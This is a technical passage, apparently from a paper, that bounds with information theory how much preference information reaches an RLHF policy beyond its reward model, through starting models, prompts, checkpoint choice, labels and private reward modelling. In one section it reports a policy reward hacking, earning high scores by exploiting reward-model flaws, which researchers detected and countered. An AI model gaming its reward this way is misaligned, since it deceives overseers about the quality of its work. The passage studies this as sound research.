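The diagram V → D → R → Π leaves out some inputs, which we need to add to find where bypass information can come from. They include the starting model B and the RL prompts X′, which were introduced earlier. Let Y be the responses that the policy generates during training, L any human labels on those responses, and C the developers' choices about training, such as when to stop. Let S be the random numbers used in reward modelling and S′ those used in policy training. Each line below lists a variable and, to the right of the arrow, its possible parents.

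```
B   ←  V
X′  ←  V
D   ←  V, B
R   ←  D, B, S
Y   ←  R, B, X′, S′
L   ←  V, Y
C   ←  V, Y
Π   ←  R, B, X′, Y, L, C, S′   (sometimes also D or S)
```

Here Π is the finished policy and Y comes from its earlier versions, so the arrows form no cycle. An arrow from V to B means that people's preferences affected the text the starting model was trained on, whether or not anyone intended the model to learn them.

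We can use the rule for open and closed paths to find the arrows that can break V → R → Π. The table lists the basic paths from V to Π that remain open when R is known. The last column shows what happens to each path when B and X′ are also known.

| Open path | How it arises | Closed if B and X′ are also known? |
|---|---|---|
| V → B → Π | The starting model carries information about people's preferences | Yes |
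| V → X′ → Π | Preferences influence which prompts developers use | Yes |
| V → L → Π | People label the policy's samples, and the policy trains on the labels | No |
| V → C → Π | Developers adjust training in the light of what they or others prefer | No |
| V → D → Π | The policy trains on the comparisons as well as on the scores | No |
| V → D ← B → Π | The starting model generated the responses that people compared | Yes |
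| V → D → R ← B → Π | The reward model and the policy both start from B | Yes |
| V → D → R ← S → Π | The two stages reuse the same random numbers | No |

All longer open paths pass through B, X′, L, C, D or S on the way to Π. The samples Y do not open a separate path, because the policy generates them from the reward model, the starting model, the prompts and fresh random numbers. They therefore add new information about V only if a person reacts to them.

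The three paths with a common effect, where two arrows meet head to head, are easy to overlook. The path V → D → R ← B → Π is open even if the starting model B is independent of V, because R is a common effect of D and B. According to Swamy and colleagues, developers often train the policy and the reward model from the same initial checkpoint, as in this path, and on the same dataset.

An open path permits dependence but doesn't determine how much there is. In a given pipeline, some of these paths might carry thousands of bits and others almost none.

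### The conditional bound

Two of the inputs, B and X′, are present in every pipeline of this kind, so assuming them away isn't an option. But the inequality can take them into account. Fix the starting model at b and the prompts at x′, and consider only the cases in which they take those values. If V and Π are independent given R in those cases, the original proof applies:

I(V;Π|B=b,X′=x′) ≤ I(V;R|B=b,X′=x′).

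Averaging over b and x′ gives the conditional bound,

I(V;Π|B,X′) ≤ I(V;R|B,X′).

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) averages over context in the same way for a chain from human values through judgements to feedback.

The conditional bound requires V and Π to be independent given R, B and X′ together. This holds if policy training uses only R, B, X′ and random numbers that are independent of V, R, B and X′ jointly. The starting model and the prompts may then carry any amount of information about V. The inputs in the table rows marked "No" can still break the bound. A developer who wants to keep one of those inputs, such as human labels L, can condition on it as well by adding it after the bar on both sides of the inequality.

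The bound limits what the policy carries about V beyond B and X′. For the policy's total information, two more steps are enough. First, adding variables can never reduce the information about V, so I(V;Π) ≤ I(V;B,X′,Π). Second, the chain rule splits the right-hand side into I(V;B,X′) + I(V;Π|B,X′), and the conditional bound applies to the second term. The result is

I(V;Π) ≤ I(V;B,X′) + I(V;R|B,X′).

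By the chain rule again, the right-hand side is I(V;B,X′,R), the information about preferences that all three inputs carry jointly. A policy can't carry more than this, but it can carry more than any one input does.

The second term can differ from I(V;R). It is smaller if the reward model repeats information already in B or X′, and it can be larger if R is hard to interpret without them, as in the example of the flipped bit and the coin. Replacing the second term with I(V;R) can therefore make the bound false.

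### Two fair bits

In this example, V is again two fair bits, the first for short summaries and the second for metric units. The reward model determines the first bit exactly and gives no information about the second. The starting model's training text contained nobody's views on summaries but many recipes, and its habitual choice of units matches the second bit with probability 90%. The RL prompts ask for summaries regardless of V, so X′ gives no information about V and can be left out.

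Reinforcement learning trains the policy to write summaries of the preferred length. The training doesn't involve recipes, so the policy still uses the starting model's units in them. Π therefore reveals the first bit exactly and the second with a 10% error.

The reward model has I(V;R) = 1 bit. The policy has

I(V;Π) = 1 + 0.531 = 1.531 bits,

which breaks the unconditional inequality. The bypass information is 0.531 bits and the loss is zero, since everything R carries about V is also in Π. The decomposition gives 1 + 0.531 − 0 = 1.531.

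Someone who already has the starting model learns nothing about units from the policy. They learn the first bit and no more, and the same is true if they look at the reward model instead:

I(V;Π|B) = I(V;R|B) = 1 bit.

The conditional bound holds with equality. The bound on the total also holds with equality, since I(V;B) + I(V;R|B) = 0.531 + 1. Reinforcement learning added exactly 1 bit to the starting model's information about V, and all of it came from the reward model.

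How much more information about V the policy can have than the reward model depends on what the starting model and the reward model have in common. Suppose B's noisy habit were about summary length instead, so that B and R both concerned the first bit. I(V;B) would still be 0.531 bits, but I(V;R|B) would fall to 0.469 bits, because B already provides some of the information that R provides. The total would be 1 bit, the same as R provides alone, so the policy could not exceed the reward model.

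Training can also destroy some of the information the starting model had. Suppose that in the original version, reinforcement learning reverses the habit about units with probability 0.1. The policy then matches the second bit 82% of the time and carries 0.320 bits about it, for a total of 1.320 bits. This is below the ceiling of 1.531 bits but still above the reward model's 1 bit.

### A design that enforces the independence

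If a user's prompt mentions an illness, a policy trained on it could repeat the details to strangers, so privacy researchers have a reason to control which data reach the policy. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, protect such records by adding noise only while training the reward model and keeping the records out of every later step.

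Their guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the output of a randomised procedure. A record here consists of the prompt, both responses and the person's choice. If two datasets differ in one record, then for every set E of possible outputs, the probability of an output in E from one dataset must be at most e^ε times the probability from the other, plus a very small number δ. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. To meet this requirement, training caps the effect of each record on each update of the reward model and adds random noise to the update.

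The rest of the design relies on the post-processing rule. If a procedure is differentially private, then applying any further procedure to its output, without going back to the data, is private to the same degree. To prove this, let g be a fixed rule that turns a reward model into a policy. The policy falls in a set E exactly when the reward model falls in the set of reward models that g turns into members of E. The privacy guarantee covers every set of possible reward models, so it covers this one. If g uses random numbers, the argument works for each value they might take, and averaging over the values preserves the guarantee.

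Cho and Sun derive the policy from the private reward model and a fixed reference model. When there are few possible responses, they use an exact formula to compute the best policy under a KL penalty. This is infeasible for a language model, so they instead draw N responses from the reference model and return the one with the highest score. They emphasise that this stage runs "without any further access" to the preference data.

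That excludes more than rereading the comparisons. The policy stage must not use a second reward model trained on the same records without noise, or a reference model fine-tuned on them. Developers must not choose N by checking results against the private records. The policy stage also must not use the random noise that went into the reward model. That noise is independent of the records, but a procedure that had both the noise and the noisy updates could subtract the noise and recover the original updates. The fresh random numbers therefore have to be independent of the records and the noise jointly, as in the earlier coin example.

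A previous approach needed noise in more places. In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) consider a pipeline with three sets of private data: example answers for supervised fine-tuning (B), comparisons for the reward model (D) and prompts for reinforcement learning (X′). They add noise during training at every stage. Noise in the last stage alone would not be enough for their method, because every policy update depends on the reward model, and through it on all the comparisons. That dependence invalidates the calculation that limits the privacy loss from each batch. Once the reward model is private, reinforcement learning can use it "as if it were a public model".

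Cho and Sun avoid the other two entry points by starting from a public model, Gemma-2B-IT, and selecting among its responses instead of retraining it. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons and a strong KL penalty, their policies fell short of the best possible value by 0.024 on average. The shortfall was 0.059 for a method that adds noise to both reward modelling and policy training, and 0.270 for one that trains the policy privately and directly on the comparisons. With a weak penalty and only 100 comparisons, however, their shortfall was 0.323, against 0.176 for the direct method.

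They also trained on 32,000 real comparisons from a public dataset of conversations. At ε = 0.5, the private reward model gave people's preferred response the higher score in 58.9% of unseen pairs, while the two rival methods reached 52% to 53%. These figures compare a reward model's scores with the probabilities that the rival policies assign to responses, so they are better evidence about the reward model than about the answers users would get.

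Differential privacy limits the influence of single records, not information about V. If nearly all of the 32,000 choices favoured short answers, a private reward model could learn that preference almost perfectly, because removing any one choice would hardly affect the result. The limit on information about V comes instead from the separation between stages. The policy depends only on the private reward model, the reference model and fresh random numbers, so V and Π are independent given R and B, and the conditional bound I(V;Π|B) ≤ I(V;R|B) applies. The unconditional bound need not apply. Gemma-2B-IT is public, but its developers trained it to follow instructions, and any information about people's preferences it acquired in that training can reach the policy without passing through the reward model.

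## Do prompts and developers' choices carry preference information past the reward model?

Most policies depend on more inputs than Cho and Sun's. Developers select prompts, add terms to the reward and pick a checkpoint, which is a copy of the policy saved during training. All of these choices can carry information about V. The starting model B can too, but it is fixed here.

The word "prompt" covers two kinds of input. The RL prompts, X′, influence the policy's weights. A user's prompt, Q, is supplied after training and influences one response but not the weights.

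### Independent prompts

Suppose policy training uses only R, X′ and fresh random numbers. If X′ is independent of V, D and the random numbers used in reward modelling, taken together, then it is also independent of V and R taken together, because R is computed from D and those random numbers. Given R, neither X′ nor the trained policy provides any further information about V, so V → R → Π is still a Markov chain.

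If the prompts are not independent, they limit their own damage. Once R is known, the policy can learn about V only from the prompts, so

I(V;Π|R) ≤ I(V;X′|R) ≤ H(X′|R).

Developers can approximate independence by taking the policy's training prompts from a different dataset than the reward model's comparisons. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes reward models trained on the Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K comparisons and policies trained on prompts from a different collection, Dolci-Instruct-RL. But the developers of a separate collection also have their own ideas about what a good assistant should do.

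### Prompts that developers choose

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that prompts written for this kind of training "dictate the training distribution of topics". This alone can carry preference information to the policy. Let V be a fair bit that records whether people mainly want help with code or with poems. The reward model R scores both kinds of answer well but contains no information about which kind people want. The developers know, and they use only RL prompts that ask for that kind. Training improves the policy Π only on those requests, so anyone who tests it can tell which kind they were. I(V;Π) is therefore 1 bit, although I(V;R) is 0.

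Given X′, neither the policy nor the reward model carries any further information about V, so the conditional bound holds. If the developers misjudge what people want 10% of the time, I(V;Π) falls to 0.531 bits.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes such choices. Some of the models' RL prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots in which many users wanted role-play. In an intermediate set of 57,819 examples, a character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times. The developers capped each character at 10 appearances. This removed information about V if V is what those users wanted, but added some if V is what the developers wanted.

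Researchers at ByteDance changed how they selected prompts after judging the policy's answers themselves. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million new prompts to an original million and saw no improvement. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the policy's answer above a reference answer that was meant to be hard to beat. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references. The policy was reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. The researchers therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores.

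For the larger model, this raised the overall score on the harder of two test sets from 34.0 to 35.1. In tests on the smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. Human evaluators also preferred the new method, scoring it 67.6 against 64.4, but that version also trained on coding and maths first, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

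The discovery that the reward model overrated some answers was information about quality that the reward model lacked, and it reached the policy through X′. It probably amounted to very few bits. An automatic procedure scored the prompts, and people decided only which end of the ranking to keep and how much of it. If they chose between the top and the bottom, and among 10%, 20% and 50%, they had six options, so their choice carried at most 2.6 bits. By contrast, someone who picked 500,000 of the five million prompts by hand could in principle encode about 2.3 million bits in the selection.

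Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, also report how they chose. They considered the prompts of three public preference datasets and ran trials:

- Unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF made the policy noticeably worse at coding and at following instructions.
- Prompts from HelpSteer3 were hard for the reward model to score reliably, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
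- Instruction-following and agentic prompts didn't suit this stage, because the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether a response met complex constraints.

The researchers chose the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts left after removing examples with missing or degenerate responses. The policy never trained on the human choices in that dataset. The researchers did use those choices when comparing the three datasets, but picking one dataset out of three conveys at most 1.6 bits. Over the whole RLHF stage, the policy's win rate, as judged by a language model, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on a benchmark of hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. These gains don't isolate the effect of the choice of prompts from that of the rest of the stage.

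### Prompts that trained the reward model

*Rufus-Air* used a reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), trained on 26 million comparisons from over 40 public sources. HH-RLHF is also a public preference dataset, so some of the RL prompts drawn from it may already have been used to train the reward model.

Other developers reuse prompts on purpose. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model that handles images and text with RL prompts drawn from the reward model's own preference data, keeping only those where the best of several responses scored well above the average. A practical reason to do this comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), which trained policies with 17 reward models and found that performance dropped significantly when the RL prompts were distributed differently from the reward model's training prompts.

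Reusing prompts from the preference data to train the policy can break the Markov chain, even if nobody had V in mind when selecting those prompts. The reward model R is a common effect of the prompts and the choices in that data, so conditioning on R opens the path V → choices → R ← prompts → Π.

For example, let V be a fair bit that represents whether people want short or long answers. The preference data contain a single comparison, on either prompt A or prompt B, chosen by a coin toss. Each prompt has a bulleted answer and a prose answer. The bulleted answer is shorter for A and longer for B. The reward model records only which format won.

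If people want short answers, bullets win on prompt A and prose wins on prompt B. If they want long answers, the results are reversed. Bullets therefore win half the time whatever people want, so R alone carries 0 bits about V. The prompt alone also carries 0 bits, but R and the prompt together determine V.

If a policy then trains on the same prompt, and training changes only its answer to that prompt, it learns to give the winning format, which on that prompt always has the length people want. Someone who examines the policy can see which prompt it trained on and which format it uses, so I(V;Π) is 1 bit. The conditional bound holds with equality, since I(V;R|X′) is also 1 bit. If a separate coin toss had picked the RL prompt, the policy would have given the preferred length only half the time, and I(V;Π) would have been 0. A mismatch of prompts hurt performance in *RewardBench 2*, and this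 is one way that could happen.

Preventing two sets of prompts from overlapping doesn't make them independent. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes 1.25 million RL prompts with no overlap with those used in supervised fine-tuning, which is a sensible precaution when the aim is generalisation. But suppose developers apply the same rule to the reward model's prompts in the example above. The policy then has to train on B if the comparison was on A, and on A if the comparison was on B. It always gives the length people don't want, which reveals the length they do want, so I(V;Π) is still 1 bit.

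In a real pipeline, the effect of reusing prompts depends on H(X′|R), the uncertainty about the prompts that remains once R is known. If R is the weights of a large network that has memorised its training prompts, X′ may add almost no information beyond R. Reuse matters most when R is a very simple model or a bare list of scores.

### Preferences that the user states in the prompt

Next, consider a prompt in use. A user wants an answer in English, French, Hindi or Arabic, each with probability 1/4, and says which in the prompt Q. Here V is this one user's wish, with an entropy of 2 bits. The policy answers in the requested language, so its response T reveals V exactly. The reward model gives an answer the same score in any of the four languages:

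I(V;T) = 2 bits, I(V;R) = 0 bits.

The response carries more information about the preference than the reward model does, because V → R → T is not a Markov chain. The information travels along V → Q → T instead. For someone who has read the prompt, the language of the response is no news:

I(V;T|Q) = H(V|Q) − H(V|Q,T) = 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

I(V;R|Q) is also 0, so the conditional bound holds.

The policy's weights also carry 0 bits about V, since training ended before this user arrived. Text sampled from the policy can still carry information about V, because this user's prompts depend on V. The earlier rule that sampled text carries no more information than the weights applies only when prompts are chosen independently of V.

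The conclusion doesn't change if the reward model gives higher scores to answers in the language the user requests. It has then learned to favour compliance for all users, which carries no information about what this particular user wants. Lambert gives an example of training data that could teach this. A prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish and adds, "Start each sentence with the letter g." The preferred response comes from a model that received the whole prompt, and the other from a model that didn't receive the added request. Lambert stresses that the prompt in the preference data has to include the request. Otherwise, a reward model might learn to favour sentences that start with g even when the user hasn't asked for them.

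Prompts can also give weaker evidence. Suppose users don't name a language, but 90% of them want a reply in the language they wrote in, and the rest are equally likely to want any of the other three. If a policy replies in the language of the prompt, its responses carry 1.37 bits of information about V. The prompt already contains all of that information, so given Q, the response again adds nothing about V.

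### Extra reward terms and written principles

Developers often add rules to the learned reward. Chang and colleagues noticed that responses had grown longer during earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful, so they added a length penalty. It lowers positive reward-model scores for over-long responses and leaves negative scores unchanged. A penalty like this can give the policy information about people's preferences that the reward model does not capture.

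If the extra term, F, is the only route around the reward model, it can carry at most H(F) of information past it. For a length limit with eight equally likely settings, that bound is 3 bits. Developers can also count F as part of R, which restores the Markov chain but may increase I(V;R). A rule with very few bits can still have a large effect on behaviour. *AutoRule* (2025) cites earlier work in which training a policy only for response length gave results comparable to those from a learned reward model.

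Other extra terms contain a lot of information, though not necessarily about V. For example, Shen and colleagues and the *Olmo 3* developers check answers to coding problems by running tests, which contain many bits about which programs work. Many of those bits are about V if V is the true quality of each response, but none are if V is whether people prefer short answers.

Written principles can enter a pipeline at several points. Liu and colleagues had language models label comparisons using written guidelines and human-labelled examples. On objective questions, the models' agreement with verified human labels was 75% without human guidance and 93% with the full procedure. The guidance evidently carried information about people's judgements, but it went into the preference data and so reached any later policy only through the reward model, R.

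*Olmo 3* instead used a language model with written instructions to score open-ended chat during reinforcement learning. Those instructions are part of the reward, so R has to include them. If developers put principles in the policy's training prompts, the principles are part of X′ and the conditional bound already accounts for them. The amount of information in such text need not be small. A page of 3,000 characters, stored at 8 bits each, can hold at most 24,000 bits, compared with 9,400 for the 50,000 noisy comparisons in the earlier example. English is predictable, so the page actually holds several times less than that maximum.

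### Choosing a checkpoint

Suppose training saves 16 checkpoints, and a person tries them all and releases number C. Before anyone chooses, the 16 checkpoints depend only on R, B, X′ and fresh random numbers, so even all of them together add nothing about V to what R, B and X′ provide. The only new information is the number C, which has an entropy of at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Therefore

I(V;Π|B,X′) ≤ I(V;R|B,X′) + 4 bits.

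The testers may form thousands of opinions, but only their choice of checkpoint affects the policy. C has an entropy of 4 bits only if all the checkpoints are equally likely to be chosen. If the testers pick the last one 85% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is only 1.2 bits.

An automatic choice may carry no preference information past the reward model. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) samples 32 responses to each of 128 validation prompts every 25 steps, averages the reward model's ten highest scores for each prompt, and keeps the checkpoint with the best average. This choice depends on V only through R, as long as the validation prompts are independent of the pair (V, R).

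Shen and colleagues instead used test results to choose a checkpoint, evaluating one every 100 steps up to step 4,000 and keeping the best. Choosing among 40 checkpoints conveys at most 5.3 bits. In their first run with the enlarged set of prompts, test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined, and the researchers found reward hacking behind the declines they examined. A test that detects reward hacking supplies information the reward model lacks.

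The last checkpoint is often not the best one. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), policies trained on a set of school maths problems did best at the last checkpoint in 2 of 12 comparisons. An automatic selection method picked the best checkpoint in 6. This is evidence that the choice of checkpoint affects performance on maths problems, but it is not evidence about preferences.

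*Olmo 3* describes people helping to select the fine-tuned model. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers shortlisted checkpoints by benchmark results, then asked each one "vibe-test" questions to inform the final selection. They ended up with a weighted average of two checkpoints. Picking two out of 16 would allow 120 combinations, or 6.9 bits, plus whatever the weighting adds. These choices came before reinforcement learning, so any information in them belongs to the starting model B.

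Bits from separate decisions add up. Ten rounds of training, each ending in a choice among 16 checkpoints, could add 40 bits. The same testers could contribute far more if training used their verdicts on individual answers, since ten thousand yes-or-no verdicts could provide up to 10,000 bits.

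## Do the policy's own samples add information about preferences?

During reinforcement learning, a policy can write hundreds of thousands of responses, far more text than people ever compared. These samples depend on V only through the policy that wrote them, so any new information about what people want has to come from whoever or whatever scores them.

### Scores from a frozen reward model

Suppose first that the reward model doesn't change while the policy trains, and that a fixed rule computes the policy's new weights from its old weights, the responses and their scores.

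Given B, X′ and the random numbers S′ used in policy training, the policy is a function of the scores it received. The starting model, the first prompts and the first random numbers determine the first responses. All of these, together with the first scores, determine the new weights. The new weights, the next prompts and the next random numbers then determine the next responses, and so on until training ends.

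The scores are a function of R, B, X′ and S′, so the conditional bound holds no matter how many responses the policy generates, provided that S′ is independent of V, R, B and X′ jointly.

The replay argument also gives a second ceiling. Suppose the run uses N scores, each of which can take k values. Then

I(V;Π|B,X′) ≤ I(V;Π|B,X′,S′) ≤ I(V;scores|B,X′,S′) ≤ N log₂ k.

The first step holds because S′ is independent of V given B and X′, so knowing S′ cannot make the policy less informative about V. If the reward model carries 9,400 bits, the ceiling for the 50,000 noisy comparisons in the earlier example, then 1,000 pass-or-fail scores limit the policy to 1,000 bits. With 100,000 scores of 16 bits each, the scores can carry up to 1.6 million bits, so the reward model's 9,400 bits are the tighter limit.

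Some methods use the scores only to choose among responses. As with choosing a checkpoint, keeping the best of n candidates conveys at most log₂ n bits, or 3 bits for the best of eight, however finely the reward model graded them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit for choosing among trained models. It also notes that the limit doesn't apply to how much the choice improves the result, since one bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one.

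### Published estimates of bits per episode

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman estimates that policy-gradient methods can learn about 1 bit from each episode, meaning one complete response and its score. These methods raise or lower the probability of each sampled response according to its advantage, which is its score minus a baseline, such as the average score of several responses to the same prompt. Each update is the advantage multiplied by a direction that depends only on the response and the current policy. Given the training history, only the advantage depends on the unknown reward function, so by the data-processing inequality, the update can carry no more information about that function than the entropy of the advantage.

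Schulman applies this to a run on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, which gives 5.3 million bits. Supervised learning supplies far more, because datasets of text typically contain around 1 bit per token. Schulman also found that an adapter with only 3 million weights matched full fine-tuning at learning maths by reinforcement learning. The bit count predicts this result, but the result doesn't measure how many bits the adapter learned.

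The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) uses the same ceiling of 1 bit for a pass-or-fail episode and divides it by the number of tokens in the response. At 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token, compared with about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A 32-bit score would raise the ceiling to 32 bits, though according to the article a model probably couldn't extract more than a few useful bits.

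The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample*, notes that a pass-or-fail score carries a full bit only when both results are equally likely. The score carries at most 0.47 bits if the policy passes 90% of the time, and at most 0.08 bits if it passes 1% of the time. A policy that almost never succeeds therefore learns very little from each attempt. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the final outcome earns a reward, any training algorithm needs, in the worst case, exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the starting model.

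All these ceilings apply to information about whatever produces the scores, which in RLHF is the reward model, including its mistakes. A policy could gain a million bits about the reward model and still have no more than 9,400 bits about V beyond what B and X′ provide.

The number of bits also doesn't predict the size of the gain. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts that a reward contains few bits, but argues that they all concern the task developers want the model to do, while most of the bits in pretraining concern something else. It notes that reinforcement learning can bring strong gains in as few as ten steps.

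Mao and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which a coin toss decides each reward. They prove that if training never uses the program that checks answers, replacing that program doesn't change the distribution of trained policies. The rewards then carry no information about which answers are correct. Yet over eight runs with coin-toss rewards, one checkpoint of the language model OLMo-2 gained an average of 26.8 percentage points on arithmetic problems, from 13.5%. Four of the runs produced most of the gain, finishing between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect was unstable, and another checkpoint lost 11.8 points on average.

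### Online and offline training from the same data

Swamy and colleagues try to explain, among other things, why the policy's own samples should help. In offline training, the policy learns directly from the original comparisons, while in online training it generates new responses for a reward model to judge. If the reward model was fitted to the original comparisons, its judgements of new responses cannot add what Swamy and colleagues call "bona fide human preferences". They also observe that, with enough computation, a developer could work out the best policy for a reward model without sampling from the policy.

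They then prove that the two routes can lead to exactly the same policy. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that optimisation is exact, that there is no reference model, and that the reward models considered are exactly those that some policy's log-probabilities can express. Maximum likelihood then produces the same policy whether developers fit it directly or fit a reward model first.

To see whether this holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained models from the Pythia family to write summaries. They trained an offline and an online policy, both with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The offline policy learned from human comparisons. For the online policy, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and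 the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. Both policies took the same number of gradient steps with the same settings, so only the training pairs differed.

There are 25 × 24 = 600 ways to choose a best and a worst summary, so each pair conveyed at most 9.2 bits. Scoring all 25 summaries at 16 bits each could have conveyed 400 bits.

With GPT-4o judging the summaries, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline policy's, and the gap stayed roughly constant with fewer human comparisons. Online training also improved a policy that had already trained offline on those comparisons, again without new human data. The improvement appeared in the training objective too, so it wasn't just a result of how GPT-4o judges summaries.

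These results don't violate the inequality. If B is the shared checkpoint and training uses no other source of information about V, both policies satisfy

I(V;Π|B) ≤ I(V;D|B).

The inequality compares each stage with the one before it on the same path, so it doesn't determine whether the online or the offline policy retains more of the information in D. Suppose the comparisons carry 10 bits about V beyond B. A reward model might retain 8 of them and pass 7 on to the online policy, while offline training retains only 5. The online policy would then retain more, even though its information passed through an extra step.

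Swamy and colleagues also tested whether extra samples make it easier to search for a good policy, even if they contain no new information. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, is easier to solve with more squares filled in, even if the original squares already determined the answer. They added prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data and had the reward model label the policy's responses. This nearly tripled the size of the online training set, but the win rate barely rose. The extra labels raised the limit on how much the policy could learn from the reward model's choices, but added no information about people's preferences to the reward model itself.

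Their preferred explanation for the success of online training is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A limited set of comparisons may then be enough to learn a simple reward model but not to learn a good policy directly, and reinforcement learning only has to search among the policies that are best for simple reward models. This predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested that in two experiments. In one, the summaries were only two words long, and online training raised the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the other, the reward was a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, so a perfect judge would have to know every reference summary and could write a perfect summary by copying it. Online training gave no improvement over offline training in that experiment. Both results fit the explanation, although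 both changes also made the task less like ordinary summarisation.

### People label the new samples

New information about V can enter when people read the policy's new responses and say which they prefer. If the policy trains on their labels L, this information can reach it through the path V → L → Π. If developers instead use the labels to refit the reward model, then V, the latest reward model and the latest policy usually don't form a Markov chain in that order, because the latest policy also depends on earlier reward models.

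To see this, we can unroll the loop. In round t, the previous policy Πₜ₋₁ generates responses, people label them, and developers fit a reward model Rₜ. Training against Rₜ then turns Πₜ₋₁ into Πₜ. With two rounds, the main arrows are:

```
V   →  L₁  →  R₁  →  Π₁
V   →  L₂  →  R₂  →  Π₂
Π₁  →  L₂     (through the responses that people label)
Π₁  →  Π₂
```

The path V → L₁ → R₁ → Π₁ → Π₂ remains open when only R₂ is known.

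Let V again be the two fair bits for short summaries and metric units. In round 1, the policy's summaries differ in length but use the same units. The labels reveal the first bit, R₁ learns it, and Π₁ writes summaries of the preferred length. In round 2, the summaries differ only in their units, so the new labels reveal the second bit. Developers fit R₂ to the new labels alone, and it scores summaries only on their units. Training against R₂ teaches the policy which units to use without changing the length of its summaries. The result is

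I(V;Π₂) = 2 bits, I(V;R₂) = 1 bit.

The policy has more information about preferences than the latest reward model, and the bypass information I(V;Π₂|R₂) is 1 bit. If the developers had fitted R₂ to the labels from both rounds, R₂ could have carried both bits and the excess would have disappeared.

A bound that always works has to count every reward model. Suppose that each round of policy training uses only the previous policy, the current reward model, prompts fixed in advance and random numbers S′ that are independent of V given B and X′. Replaying the run from B, X′, S′ and the reward models then gives

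I(V;Πₜ|B,X′) ≤ I(V;R₁,…,Rₜ|B,X′,S′).

By the chain rule, the right-hand side is the sum of the information each reward model adds to the ones before it. In the example, this is 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

The random numbers S′ have to appear on the right side of the bound because they affect the responses that people label, and therefore the later reward models. The earlier example of bulleted and prose answers shows why if chance in the first round, rather than the prompt, decides which format is shorter. When the second reward model records only which format won, the reward models alone carry no information about V, but the policy's answers reveal it completely. Without S′, the bound would become 1 ≤ 0, which is false.

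A comparison with a 25% error rate carries at most 0.189 bits about V, regardless of earlier labels. Five rounds of 10,000 such comparisons so have the same upper limit as one batch of 50,000, about 9,400 bits.

Repetition can bring the total closer to the ceiling. Suppose the ideal length of an answer is equally likely to be any of 1,024 values, and people always prefer whichever of two answers is closer to it. Each choice then shows which side of the midpoint between the two lengths the ideal is on. Ten comparisons chosen in advance can divide the range into at most 11 parts, which gives at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. If each comparison depends on the previous answers, it can halve the remaining range, and ten comparisons give all 10 bits. A policy that has moved towards what people want can supply useful pairs, because its responses fall in the range that is still in doubt. But if its responses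 become almost identical, people are choosing between near-equals, and their choices carry almost no information.

### What unlimited comparisons leave out

More labels help only if they can carry the relevant information. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that a policy can remain clearly suboptimal even if developers collect unlimited, noiseless comparisons during training. The theorem doesn't assume that annotators disagree.

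The paper models a language model as a set of strategies learned in pretraining, plus a rule for choosing one for each query. Later training changes only that rule. There are far more possible queries than the model can tell apart, so it can't always choose the best strategy. An annotator can compare the results of any two strategies on any query, but never says how much better one result is.

The missing information can matter a great deal. Suppose a model has two strategies, direct and cautious, and can't distinguish three equally common types of query. The table shows two possible sets of values for the results.

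| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1: direct | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Possibility 1: cautious | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Possibility 2: direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Possibility 2: cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The direct strategy wins on the first two types and loses on the third under either possibility. So if a fair bit V decides which possibility is true, even infinitely many noiseless comparisons provide 0 bits of information about V. A single score for the direct strategy on the first type is enough to determine V, because that score is 0.6 under one possibility and 1 under the other.

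Zhao and colleagues show that, for any pretrained model and any algorithm that uses only comparisons, some set of values makes the best achievable policy worth many times more than the one the algorithm produces. The ratio grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't show how often real preferences are this unfavourable.

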